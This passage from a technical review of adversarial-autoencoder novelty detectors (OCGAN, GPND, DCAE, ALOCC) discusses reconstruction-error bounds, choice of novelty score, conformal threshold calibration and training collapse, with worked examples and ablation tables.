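$$\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert \;\ge\; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - m \rVert - \varepsilon$$

So a small imperfection in the decoder does little harm when novel inputs are far from the familiar ones. When they are close, even a perfect decoder doesn't help much. If the left pixels of a novel image are 0.45, while those of familiar images are 0.5 or more, the bound on its mean squared error is only 0.00125, which may be lower than the error on many familiar images.

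### Parts of the cube that training misses

Perera and colleagues acknowledge that training can't sample every region of the cube, particularly when the code is long. The instructions for their code set the latent dimension to 16 for MNIST. Halving a 16-dimensional cube along every axis gives $2^{16}$, or 65,536, smaller cubes, so a training run with 64 random codes per batch would reach any particular one about once in 1,000 batches. Yi's version has codes of 288 numbers, and the same division gives about $5 \times 10^{86}$ smaller cubes.

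The released script covers even less of the cube. To train the decoder, it draws numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and applies tanh to them, so the codes start between about −0.76 and 0.76. With 16 numbers per code, that range is only about 1.3% of the cube's volume. The search can move codes out of this range, but the script takes one gradient step instead of five and starts the search only after 150 passes through the data. Reconstruction still trains the decoder on familiar codes outside the range, but the image discriminator affects the decoder mainly within it. The script also gives the latent term a weight of 10, which the paper does not mention, and updates the classifier after the discriminators.

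The codes of familiar images can't fill a large cube either, because MNIST has only about 7,000 images of each digit and there are 65,536 smaller cubes. Makhzani and colleagues warn that a deterministic encoder with a fixed training set may distribute codes unevenly, and suggest adding randomness to the encoder to smooth the distribution. OCGAN's input noise should have this effect, because the same image gets a slightly different code each time. In Makhzani and colleagues' tests, however, autoencoders with random and deterministic encoders gave similar results as generators.

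### Matching a distribution is weaker than covering every point

Even with unlimited sampling, the GAN objective wouldn't enforce the second condition strictly, because it is an average. Suppose 99% of random codes decode to images with exactly the right distribution, and 1% decode to images of another class. By the formula from the first section, the objective against the best discriminator is −1.379, compared with −1.386 for a perfect decoder, a penalty of only 0.007. If the bad region is one of the 65,536 smaller cubes, the penalty is about 0.00001.

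Even a small bad region can be a serious problem for the detector, because training determines how often familiar images get codes there, but not how often novel images do. An encoder could map every 1 to the same small region. The denoising autoencoder trained on 8s apparently did this, using points between familiar codes. The detector would then miss nearly all the 1s, even though almost every random code still decoded to an 8. Searching for bad codes therefore makes sense, although random codes rarely reveal a problem.

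The second condition can also conflict with the data, since a continuous decoder must produce blends if familiar images fall into separate groups. Images of one digit may be varied enough to form a nearly continuous set, but images of nine digits probably don't form one. An, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested OCGAN with nine familiar classes and one novel class in *OAAE*. Its mean AUROC was 0.67 on MNIST and 0.52 on CIFAR-10. With 1 as the novel digit, the AUROC was 0.08, so OCGAN nearly always reconstructed a 1 better than a familiar digit. Blends could explain this, but 1s also have few bright pixels, which tends to keep their squared errors low. OCGAN was designed for a single familiar class, and An and colleagues were comparing it with their own method.

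The decoder can also produce too few images. It may generate only some of the familiar ones, or the encoder may give many of them nearly the same code. Either way, in-class inputs get high errors. Roy, Zhao and Curtis (2026), in *Bayesian Inversion Beyond the Generator's Range*, describe the same limitation in geophysics. They trained adversarial autoencoders, with and without input noise, on simulated rock structures. Researchers often use such a decoder to search for an underground structure that fits seismic measurements, but the search cannot find the true structure if it lies outside the decoder's range. Roy and colleagues expect this to happen with real structures because the training images are imperfect and the code is short, so they allow solutions outside the range. A novelty detector relies on novel inputs lying outside the decoder's range, but it raises false alarms when unusual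 in-class inputs lie outside it too.

### Uniform or Gaussian

Makhzani and colleagues mostly use Gaussian priors, as do Roy and colleagues. A Gaussian is convenient for generating images because nearly all random draws fall where the decoder is well trained. It is less suitable for the lower-bound argument because it has no edge. The encoder's output must be able to take any value, and a novel input may get a code far in the tails, which random draws almost never reach.

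A version of the earlier diagonal example shows how complete this failure can be. Suppose each familiar point is $(t, t)$, with $t$ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and no noise is added to the input. The encoder averages the two coordinates, and the decoder outputs that average twice. The codes of familiar points match the Gaussian prior exactly, codes drawn from the prior decode to the exact distribution of familiar points, and every familiar point has zero reconstruction error. Neither discriminator can do better than chance. But the autoencoder also reconstructs $(100, 100)$ perfectly, although a familiar point that far from the origin is practically impossible.

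If $t$ is now uniform between −1 and 1 and the codes are limited to the same range, the best reconstruction of (100, 100) is close to (1, 1), with a mean squared error of about 9,801. The limit on the encoder's output matters more here than the uniform prior, because without the limit (100, 100) could still get the code 100 and have zero error.

One can also limit codes when the prior is Gaussian, as f-AnoGAN does by keeping every coordinate within one standard deviation of the mean. This excludes the tails but also codes that are ordinary under the prior, so the encoder has fewer ways to represent familiar images. A uniform prior avoids this because the limit and the prior cover the same region.

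Random codes drawn uniformly from the cube still rarely fall near its corners, because the corners take up almost no volume. The probability that all 16 coordinates lie within 0.05 of −1 or 1 is $0.05^{16}$, or about $10^{-21}$. But tanh gives values close to −1 or 1 when its input is a large negative or positive number, so an unusual image that produces such inputs throughout the encoder's last layer gets a code near a corner. If novel images tend to get these codes, the decoder's behaviour near the corners matters much more than its effect on the training loss suggests.

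OAAE combines a Gaussian prior with both kinds of discriminator, but An and colleagues don't use the reconstruction error as the novelty score, so the detector doesn't depend on this bound. GPND, another detector with two discriminators, also uses a score other than the reconstruction error.

### What each part adds on MNIST

Perera and colleagues tested the autoencoder on MNIST with no discriminators and then added the other parts one after another. The table gives the mean AUROC and the share of pairs of one familiar and one novel image in which the familiar image scored higher, which is one minus the AUROC.

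| Version | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder alone | 0.957 | 4.3% |
| With latent discriminator | 0.959 | 4.1% |
| With latent and image discriminators | 0.971 | 2.9% |
| With both discriminators and the search | 0.975 | 2.5% |

The full system removed about two fifths of the autoencoder's errors. The latent discriminator alone gave almost no improvement, as expected from the argument above, because it spreads out the familiar codes but does not stop the decoder from producing other digits from the codes between them. The image discriminator, which addresses this problem directly, accounted for two thirds of the total gain.

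The test doesn't include a version with an image discriminator but no latent one. The 0.012 gained in the third row could therefore come from the image discriminator alone or from the combination of the two discriminators. The released code doesn't offer that version either. Its options are a plain autoencoder, ALOCC, an autoencoder with a latent discriminator, and OCGAN. ALOCC has an image discriminator and no latent one, but that discriminator evaluates reconstructions instead of images from random codes.

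Perera and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the differences of 0.002 and 0.004 could be due to chance. The starting autoencoder also matters more than any of the additions. An earlier autoencoder in the paper's comparison, also without a discriminator, had a mean AUROC of 0.877 on MNIST, and the gap between it and the starting autoencoder was more than four times the gain from all three additions.

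Yi ran a second test of the search, with longer codes and almost no input noise. The mean AUROC over the ten digits was 0.948 without the search and 0.960 with it, a larger gain than in the original paper. The search helped with eight of the ten digits, most of all with 5, where the AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.961. It also raised the AUROC for 8 from 0.876 to 0.901, but slightly lowered it for 1 and 9. Yi trained each version only once per digit, so the individual changes are uncertain.

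## Choosing the novelty score and the threshold

OCGAN scores an input by its pixel error and doesn't need its discriminators after training. The same networks can be used to compute several other scores. In the table, $\hat{x} = G(E(x))$ is the reconstruction, $D$ is the image discriminator, $f$ is the output of one of $D$'s intermediate layers, and $p_Z$ is the density of familiar codes. Higher scores indicate more novel inputs.

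| Score | Formula | Novel inputs it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ | Those the network rebuilds well |
| Discriminator output | $-\log D(\hat{x})$ | Those whose reconstruction looks familiar |
| Feature distance | $\lVert f(x) - f(\hat{x}) \rVert$ | Those rebuilt well, or badly in ways that don't change the features |
| Code distance | $\lVert E(x) - E(\hat{x}) \rVert$ | Those rebuilt well, or badly in ways that don't change the code |
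| Code likelihood | $-\log p_Z(E(x))$ | Those with an ordinary code |

### What each score misses

Pixel error can miss novel inputs, and it can also be high for familiar ones. Suppose a digit has a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. If the decoder draws the stroke one pixel too far to the left, 40 pixels are wrong, but if it leaves the stroke out, only 20 are. When An and colleagues trained an adversarial autoencoder on the digits 0 to 8, some of those familiar digits had higher errors than the average 9. They attribute this to traits such as rotation and stroke thickness. The problem is worse for photographs, which can vary widely within a class. Mesarcik and colleagues point out that the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 include both the cockpit of a parked Boeing 747 and a fighter jet in flight.

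Scoring the reconstruction with the discriminator involves no comparison with the input. This can work in ALOCC, where novel inputs tend to come out distorted. But OCGAN is trained to make every code decode to a familiar image, and if training succeeds, the reconstruction of a novel input looks as real as any other. Applying the discriminator to the input itself avoids this problem, but Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019), in *Anomaly scores for generative models*, quote Goodfellow's warning that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things". It learns to separate real data from the output of one generator, so it helps only if the novel inputs resemble that output.

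Feature distance and code distance can both ignore harmless pixel differences, but neither is reliably better. With nine familiar classes, Mesarcik and colleagues got their best results with code distance on MNIST and with discriminator features on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With one familiar class, plain pixel error was best on CIFAR-10. In all these cases, they compared the input with the reconstructions of its nearest neighbours among the training codes.

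Code distance has a further weakness when the same encoder produces both codes. If the autoencoder copies a novel input perfectly, the two codes are identical and the score is zero. GANomaly partly avoids this by using a separate second encoder. OAAE uses one encoder and measures the angle between the two codes, so it also misses any change that only lengthens or shortens a code. With nine familiar classes, An and colleagues still report a mean AUROC of 0.970 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.95 and 0.527 for RaPP, which compares the input and its reconstruction in every hidden layer of the encoder. But OAAE's training used the class labels of the familiar images, so its higher scores may not be due to the angle.

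Code likelihood alone can miss novel inputs because an encoder maps many inputs to the same code. In the earlier diagonal example, the encoder averages two coordinates, so (10, −9) gets the code 0.5, the same as the familiar point (0.5, 0.5). Pixel error detects this input because the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a mean squared error of about 90. Pixel error misses (100, 100), which has zero error, but code likelihood detects it because its code, 100, is far from any familiar code.

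It therefore makes sense to add a term for the code, and a simple one is the distance from the input's code to its nearest neighbours among the training codes. In a test by Mesarcik and colleagues, adding this term raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.738 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.913 to 0.921 on MNIST.

### GPND

*Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (GPND; Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues, 2018) combines the reconstruction error and the code in a single likelihood. GPND has a latent discriminator and an image discriminator, which evaluates images decoded from random codes, as in OCGAN. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and nothing limits the encoder's output. GPND lacks OCGAN's classifier and search for bad codes, but its networks otherwise train against each other much as OCGAN's do.

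After training, GPND encodes all the training images and fits a generalised Gaussian to their codes, which gives $p_Z$. The distribution's shape is adjustable, so it can correct for codes that don't quite match the prior.

To score an image $x$, GPND computes its code $z = E(x)$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x} = G(z)$. The reconstruction lies on the learned surface, the set of all images that the decoder can produce. Near $\hat{x}$ this surface is almost flat, so for a nearby code $z'$

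$$G(z') \approx G(z) + J\,(z' - z)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each of the $m$ pixels and one column for each of the $d$ numbers in the code. Each entry is the rate at which one pixel changes as one number in the code changes.

The decoder turns a tiny ball of codes around $z$ into an ellipsoid on the surface. The singular values $s_1, \ldots, s_d$ of $J$ are the factors by which the decoder stretches the ball along the ellipsoid's axes, so it multiplies the ball's volume by their product. The same familiar images now occupy this new volume, so their density is divided by that product.

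Familiar images also deviate from the surface, because of noise and detail that the code doesn't hold. GPND assumes that these deviations are at right angles to the surface and independent of the position along it. The likelihood is then a product of two parts:

$$p(x) \approx \underbrace{\frac{p_Z(z)}{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_d}}_{\text{along the surface}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{m-d}{2}\right)}{2\pi^{\frac{m-d}{2}}\, r^{\,m-d-1}}\; p_R(r)}_{\text{away from the surface}}$$

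The distance from $x$ to the surface is $r$, and $p_R$ is the density of such distances in the training data, which GPND estimates with a histogram. The fraction in front of $p_R$ is one over the area of a sphere of radius $r$ in $m-d$ dimensions, because GPND treats a deviation of a given size as equally likely in every direction. The exponent of $r$ should be $m-d-1$, as in the group's later paper, but the 2018 paper has $m-d$.

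### A two-dimensional example

Šmídl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve that also works well for GPND's formula. Let the decoder be $G(z) = (z^2, z)$ and the encoder return the second coordinate. The surface is then a parabola lying on its side. Suppose the codes follow the standard Gaussian prior and familiar points deviate from the curve by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1.

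The Jacobian has one column, $(2z, 1)$, so its only singular value is that column's length, $\sqrt{4z^2+1}$. At $z = 0$ this is 1, so a small step in the code moves the output by the same amount. At $z = 1$ it is about 2.24, so familiar points are spread more thinly there. The density of the codes at $z = 1$ is 0.242, so the density along the curve there is 0.242 / 2.24, or about 0.11.

| Input | Code | Pixel error | Along the curve | Away from the curve | Likelihood |
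|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| (25, 5) | 5 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

Pixel error alone fails to flag (25, 5) as novel, and the code's likelihood alone fails to flag (−0.5, 0), which has the most likely code of all. The product is tiny for both points, so it flags both.

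GPND's likelihood doesn't help detect novel images that the decoder can reconstruct from codes between those of normal images. If a decoder trained on 8s produces a 1 from a code between the codes of two 8s, a 1 with that code has both a low reconstruction error and a likely code. GPND therefore depends on the image discriminator to stop the decoder from producing 1s from such codes.

In real images the two parts also differ greatly in scale. With 784 pixels and a code of 16 numbers, the exponent of $r$ is 767, so doubling the distance from the surface multiplies the sphere's area by about $10^{231}$. Moving one number in the code from 0 to 5 divides the Gaussian density by less than a million, so the part away from the surface can easily outweigh the other. The software released by Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues has a setting called "multiplier for power correction", with a default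 of 0.2, which doesn't appear in the paper's formula. The name suggests that it shrinks this exponent, in which case the results may depend on it.

### Results on MNIST

Pidhorskyi and colleagues trained GPND on one digit at a time and compared it with three simpler versions. The table gives the results when half of the test images were novel. The last column is the share of novel images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

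| Version | AUROC | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPND | 0.980 | 8.9% |
| With a variational autoencoder instead | 0.959 | 17.0% |
| Without the image discriminator | 0.953 | 18.6% |
| Plain autoencoder, scored by reconstruction error | 0.928 | 23.7% |

The image discriminator added 0.027 to the AUROC and halved the number of novel images accepted. This fits the argument about interpolation, and OCGAN's image discriminator also helped more than its latent one. The evidence for the latent discriminator is weaker here, since a variational autoencoder with the same novelty score did slightly better. The plain autoencoder differs from the version above it in both its training and its novelty score, so the gap of 0.025 can't be attributed to the likelihood alone.

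The paper also reports F1 scores, but these are harder to trust. Familiar images appear to be the positives, so when 10% of the images are novel, accepting every image as familiar gives an F1 of 0.947. The plain autoencoder's F1 in that test was only 0.848, so its threshold must have been poor, which inflates GPND's lead in F1.

Šmídl and colleagues provide a better test of the likelihood itself. They derived a very similar score and compared it with reconstruction error, using autoencoders with no discriminator on ten small tabular data sets. Their score had the higher AUROC on all ten when they used labelled anomalies to choose the network settings, and on nine when they didn't. The anomalies were deliberately easy, so the results may differ for harder ones.

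### Doing without the Jacobian

Computing the Jacobian for a single image took about 20 milliseconds and finding its singular values another 4. Almohsen, Keaton and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Isometric Adversarial Autoencoders*, report that this step also adds a lot of noise to the likelihood. Their version, GPNDI, trains the decoder to preserve distances, so that a small step in the code moves the image by the same amount in any direction. If $u$ is a random direction of length one, the extra loss for the decoder is

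$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\lVert J u \rVert - 1)^2\right]$$

When this loss is zero, every singular value is 1 and the product drops out of the formula. A corresponding loss trains the encoder to map each input to the code of the nearest point on the surface. The original GPND assumes that the reconstruction is this nearest point but doesn't train for it. With both properties, $r$ is the distance between the input and its reconstruction, and scoring needs no Jacobian.

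The AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.980 to 0.988. The difference was larger when all of CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and crops from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, were the novel data. GPND's AUROC was 0.358, well below chance, while GPNDI's was 0.960. In the 2018 paper, GPND's AUROC was at least 0.901 when CIFAR-10 was tested against six other sets of novel images, so a likelihood that works on several kinds of novelty can still fail on another.

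*Beyond the Known* (Asad, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) uses GPND's likelihood with a smaller network. It reports an F1 of 0.972 on MNIST when half the images are novel, compared with 0.94 for GPND.

### Setting the threshold

Pidhorskyi and colleagues chose GPND's threshold and code size on MNIST by looking for the highest F1 on validation images that included other digits as simulated outliers. Someone who has only familiar data can't do this. The F1 scores depend on the threshold, but the AUROC doesn't, and codes of 16 to 64 numbers performed about equally well, so these choices probably did little to inflate the AUROC values above.

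Using known anomalies to choose the threshold is still common. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), on attacks against industrial control systems and similar targets, picks the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), on a research reactor, takes the 90th to 99th percentiles of the errors on normal profiles as candidate thresholds, but uses abnormal profiles to choose among them.

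Other detectors set the threshold from familiar data alone. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) sets it at the mean training error plus, for example, 2.5 standard deviations. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses 5 standard deviations and assumes that the errors roughly follow a normal distribution. If they do, about one familiar input in 3.5 million exceeds the threshold. But reconstruction errors can't be negative and often have a long upper tail. If they follow an exponential distribution, the same rule flags about one familiar input in 400.

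A percentile avoids this assumption. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on the training data. However, training lowers the errors on those data, so familiar inputs outside the training set tend to have higher errors, and more than 5% of them may exceed the threshold.

The solution is to hold back some familiar inputs, called the calibration set, and never train on them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give an exact rule. With $n$ calibration inputs and a score $s$ that is higher for more novel inputs, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

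$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs with a score of at least } s(x)}{n+1}$$

The detector flags $x$ if $u(x)$ is at most the chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration images and a rate of 1%, it flags $x$ if at most nine of them score at least as high as $x$, because (1 + 9) / 1,000 = 0.01. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest calibration score, and $x$ must score above it to be flagged. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the method as a single threshold on the score.

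The rule limits false alarms to 1% with any score, even a poor one, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch novel images. A new familiar image comes from the same distribution as the 999 calibration images, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, and it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. A 1% rate requires at least 99 calibration images, because with fewer the p-value can't be as low as 0.01.

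The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms every time they use the detector. With 999 images, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth keeps the true rate at or below 1% for about 97% of sets, but the detector then misses more novel inputs. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of protection against unlucky calibration sets at every threshold at once.

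All of this assumes that future familiar inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A new camera or a change in lighting can break that assumption and raise the false-alarm rate. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), which covers intrusions into electrical substation networks, advises recalibrating on local normal traffic before deployment. If the calibration set contains a few unnoticed novel inputs, they usually take up the highest scores and raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that the false-alarm rate then often falls well below the target.

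### When novel inputs are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. It flags 90 of the novel inputs and 999 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

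Some common ways of choosing a threshold don't take this rarity into account. The substation study maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, the index is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. A lower threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs with 5% false alarms has a higher index, 0.90, but it gives 4,995 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

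One can instead set a target for the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts their p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k/m$ times the target, and flags the first $k$ inputs. The p-values depend on each other because they share a calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still meets its target on average. However, the dependence invalidates Fisher's test, which combines p-values to decide whether a batch contains any novel inputs. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, that test's chance of a false alarm rises from a nominal 5% to 20.5%.

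Such a target needs a lot of calibration data. To flag 100 of the 100,000 inputs with a target of 10%, the procedure requires p-values of at most 0.1 × 100 / 100,000, or 0.0001. No p-value can be that low with fewer than 9,999 calibration images, and MNIST has only about 7,000 images of each digit. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides upper bounds on the share of false alarms that hold for all thresholds at once, so a user can look at the flagged inputs before choosing a threshold.

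## Collapse, unstable training and when to stop

If training goes wrong, a calibrated threshold still keeps the false-alarm rate at its target, but the detector misses more novel inputs. Adversarial training can damage an autoencoder in two ways that are easy to confuse. In code collapse, the encoder gives different in-class inputs nearly the same code. In mode collapse, the decoder produces only some of the kinds of image in the training data. In both cases, the autoencoder reconstructs some in-class inputs badly, so their scores overlap with those of novel inputs.

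### An example with two familiar values

Suppose each input is a single number, and half of the familiar inputs are +1 and half are −1. A working autoencoder rebuilds both values exactly. It turns a novel input of 0.5 into +1, the nearest familiar value, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Every familiar input has an error of 0, so the AUROC is 1.

Suppose mode collapse leaves a decoder that outputs only +1. The novel input still has an error of 0.25, but the familiar inputs at −1 now have an error of 4. Only half of the familiar inputs have a lower error than the novel one, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs must be at least 4, so the detector accepts everything from −1 to 3.

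Code collapse can produce the same errors. Suppose the decoder works, turning positive codes into +1 and negative codes into −1, but the encoder gives every input the code 0.3. All the reconstructions are again +1. Decoding random codes distinguishes the two failures, because this decoder produces both +1 and −1, while the collapsed decoder produces only +1.

Without an image discriminator, code collapse can be even worse. If both familiar values have the same code and the decoder minimises squared error, its best output is their average, 0. Every familiar input then has an error of 1. If the novel input gets the same code, its error is 0.25, so the AUROC is 0.

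The table gives the signs of each failure for codes that should be uniform between −1 and 1.

| Check | Healthy | Code collapse | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each number in the familiar codes | About 1/3 | Near 0 if the codes bunch together, near 1 if they crowd at both edges | Can look normal |
| Images from random codes | As varied as the training images | Can look normal | Nearly identical, or of only a few kinds |
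| Error on held-out familiar images | Low | High | High for the missing kinds |

Normal-looking codes can still be useless. Wang, Du and colleagues (2019) describe in *adVAE* how a powerful decoder in a variational autoencoder can learn to produce realistic data without using the code. The encoder can then drop most of the information about the input to match the prior without penalty. They warn that this can lead to many false alarms.

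GAN training is prone to collapse because the two networks are updated alternately. While the discriminator is fixed, the decoder does best by producing only the image that gets the highest discriminator output. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the decoder switches to another. In the example, the GAN objective against the best discriminator is −0.95 when the decoder outputs only +1 and −1.39 when it outputs both values equally often. The decoder minimises this objective, so outputting both values is better in theory, but alternating updates may never reach that solution.

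### Can OCGAN's encoder collapse?

Park, Jung and Teoh (2020), in *Compact Surjective Encoding Autoencoder for Unsupervised Novelty Detection*, argue that the latent discriminator is one of two parts of OCGAN that can cause code collapse. The encoder acts as the generator against this discriminator, so it can suffer the same mode collapse as a GAN's generator, but in the codes it outputs.

The other part is the tanh at the end of the encoder, which keeps every code inside the cube. Tanh is almost flat for large inputs. It turns 3 into 0.995 and 5 into 0.9999, so two images that differ by 2 before the tanh differ by only 0.005 in their codes. The slope is about 0.01 at 3 and 0.0002 at 5. Every gradient that reaches the encoder is multiplied by this slope, so codes near an edge are hard to move back.

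Codes can still differ from one another when their values crowd at the edges. A code of 16 numbers, each close to −1 or 1, can be near any of the 65,536 corners of the code space. The encoder can keep broad differences between images this way, but it loses the small ones.

The argument is plausible, but Park and colleagues cite weak evidence for it. They say that Perera and colleagues' OCGAN paper found this collapse experimentally, but the paper actually reports that some random codes decode to the wrong digit, such as a 0 from a network trained on 9s. That is too much variety rather than too little, and it doesn't show that the codes of familiar images had crowded together.

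### The remedies

Park and colleagues keep OCGAN's two discriminators and uniform prior but drop the classifier and the search for bad codes. They first called their model CSE-AE, then renamed it DCAE in a later version of the paper, *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection*. The model differs from OCGAN in five main ways.

The encoder's output is linear, so it has no flat regions. Only the latent discriminator now draws the codes into the cube, and it trains only on familiar images. Park and colleagues expect the codes of novel images to land in the cube too, because deep networks tend to treat unfamiliar inputs like familiar ones. Their plots of 100-dimensional codes support this for the novel test images they used. But this is only a tendency, whereas tanh guarantees that every code stays in the cube. They also say that remote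 inputs are generally easy to rebuild badly, which the earlier diagonal example contradicts.

The model also has to rebuild random codes. It decodes a random code $s$ into an image, encodes the image again and compares the two codes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{code} = \mathbb{E}_s\,\lVert s - E(G(s)) \rVert_1$$

This loss penalises both kinds of collapse. If the decoder produces the same image from two codes, the encoder can't recover both. If the encoder gives every image the same code, it can't recover the random codes. The best constant guess for a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is 0, which is wrong by 0.5 on average, so under complete collapse the average loss is at least 50 for a code of 100 numbers.

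An autoencoder that learns to rebuild a code also learns to rebuild the image decoded from it. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $K$, the error in the image is at most $K$ times the error in the code. The code reconstruction loss therefore trains the autoencoder on familiar-looking images that aren't in the training set. However, if the decoded images are poor, the autoencoder learns to rebuild unfamiliar images, which the later paper acknowledges would harm detection. On MNIST, the decoder learned to produce extreme examples of the familiar digit. Reducing the weight of this loss from 1 to 0.001 raised the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.972.

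The reconstruction loss compares discriminator features as well as pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{feat} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l=0}^{4} \lVert f_l(x) - f_l(\hat{x}) \rVert_1$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the image itself, and $f_1$ to $f_4$ are the outputs of four layers of the image discriminator. If a reconstruction loses a feature that the discriminator uses, the loss increases even when few pixels change.

The remaining two changes stabilise training. All four networks use spectral normalisation, as in ALAD. The weights of $\mathcal{L}_{code}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{feat}$ rise gradually from zero to their full values, because networks learn to reconstruct faster than they learn the adversarial game. Park and colleagues say that if the weights are too high, the model becomes an ordinary autoencoder that can't generate images. Training takes 500,000 steps, which they call relatively long but necessary for stability.

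### Did the remedies prevent collapse?

Park and colleagues tested the model on CIFAR-10 with one familiar class at a time, using three novelty scores. The table gives the mean AUROC for each. Feature distance compares the original and the reconstruction in the last of the four discriminator layers. The angle score subtracts the average from each set of features, then measures the angle between them. The row with tanh comes from the later paper.

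| Version | Pixel error | Feature distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.607 | – | – |
| Two discriminators, tanh output | 0.632 | 0.662 | 0.680 |
| Two discriminators, linear output | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.708 |
| Linear output, with feature matching | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.727 |
| Full model, which also rebuilds random codes | 0.635 | 0.712 | 0.741 |

The later paper concludes that tanh collapses the codes and spoils the reconstruction of familiar images. If so, the pixel score should be worse with tanh, but it is the same either way. The linear output improves only the two feature scores, perhaps because it preserves details that affect the discriminator's features more than the pixels. The ablation compares AUROC values, not the codes or the errors on familiar images, so it shows that a linear output can improve detection but not that collapse was why tanh did worse.

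The choice of score mattered more than any of the remedies. Switching the full model from pixel error to the angle score adds 0.107, while making all the changes to the tanh version adds only 0.002 under pixel error and 0.062 under the angle score. Rebuilding random codes lowers the result under pixel error.

The full model's AUROC of 0.741 is well above OCGAN's 0.657, but OCGAN uses pixel error as its novelty score, and the full model does slightly worse than OCGAN when it uses the same score. OCGAN also had the advantage of preprocessed images. The two models perform similarly on easier images, with both reaching 0.975 on MNIST and the full model reaching 0.932 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.924 for OCGAN.

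### Does rebuilding every training image prevent mode collapse?

An ordinary GAN's generator receives only random numbers and never has to reproduce a training image, so it can leave out some kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse. ALOCC's autoencoder $R$ receives the training images. Sabokrou and colleagues argue that it therefore learns the whole range of familiar data, but they don't measure whether it does.

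The two-value example supports part of the argument. If the autoencoder outputs only +1, the average squared error is 2. ALOCC gives the pixel term a weight of 0.4, so this adds 0.8 to the loss. The adversarial term adds another 0.43, which would be the only penalty in an ordinary GAN. The pixel term also pushes the output toward −1 for each input at −1, which gives the autoencoder a direct way out of the collapse.

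The protection is weaker for rare kinds of image. If only 1% of familiar inputs are −1, ignoring them adds 0.016 to the loss through the pixel term and 0.007 through the adversarial term. A detector could therefore ignore a rare kind with hardly any change in its training loss, and then raise a false alarm for nearly every example of it. $R$ receives only the training set, which may contain few or no examples of rare kinds, although Sabokrou and colleagues write that it receives "all possible samples" of the familiar class.

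The argument also doesn't apply to images decoded from random codes, because they have no originals to be compared with. In OCGAN and CSE-AE, the decoder could rebuild the training images from their own codes and still produce a narrow range of images elsewhere in the cube. The latent discriminator is meant to prevent this by spreading out the familiar codes, so the problem can remain if the discriminator fails.

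A detector that scores images with its discriminator can still perform poorly when it is trained with a pixel loss. In Perera and colleagues' tests, ALOCC had a mean AUROC of 0.88 on MNIST and 0.753 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.899 and 0.908 for an autoencoder without a discriminator. Mode collapse may not be the reason, since ALOCC's score depends on a discriminator that keeps changing during training.

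### Swings from one epoch to the next

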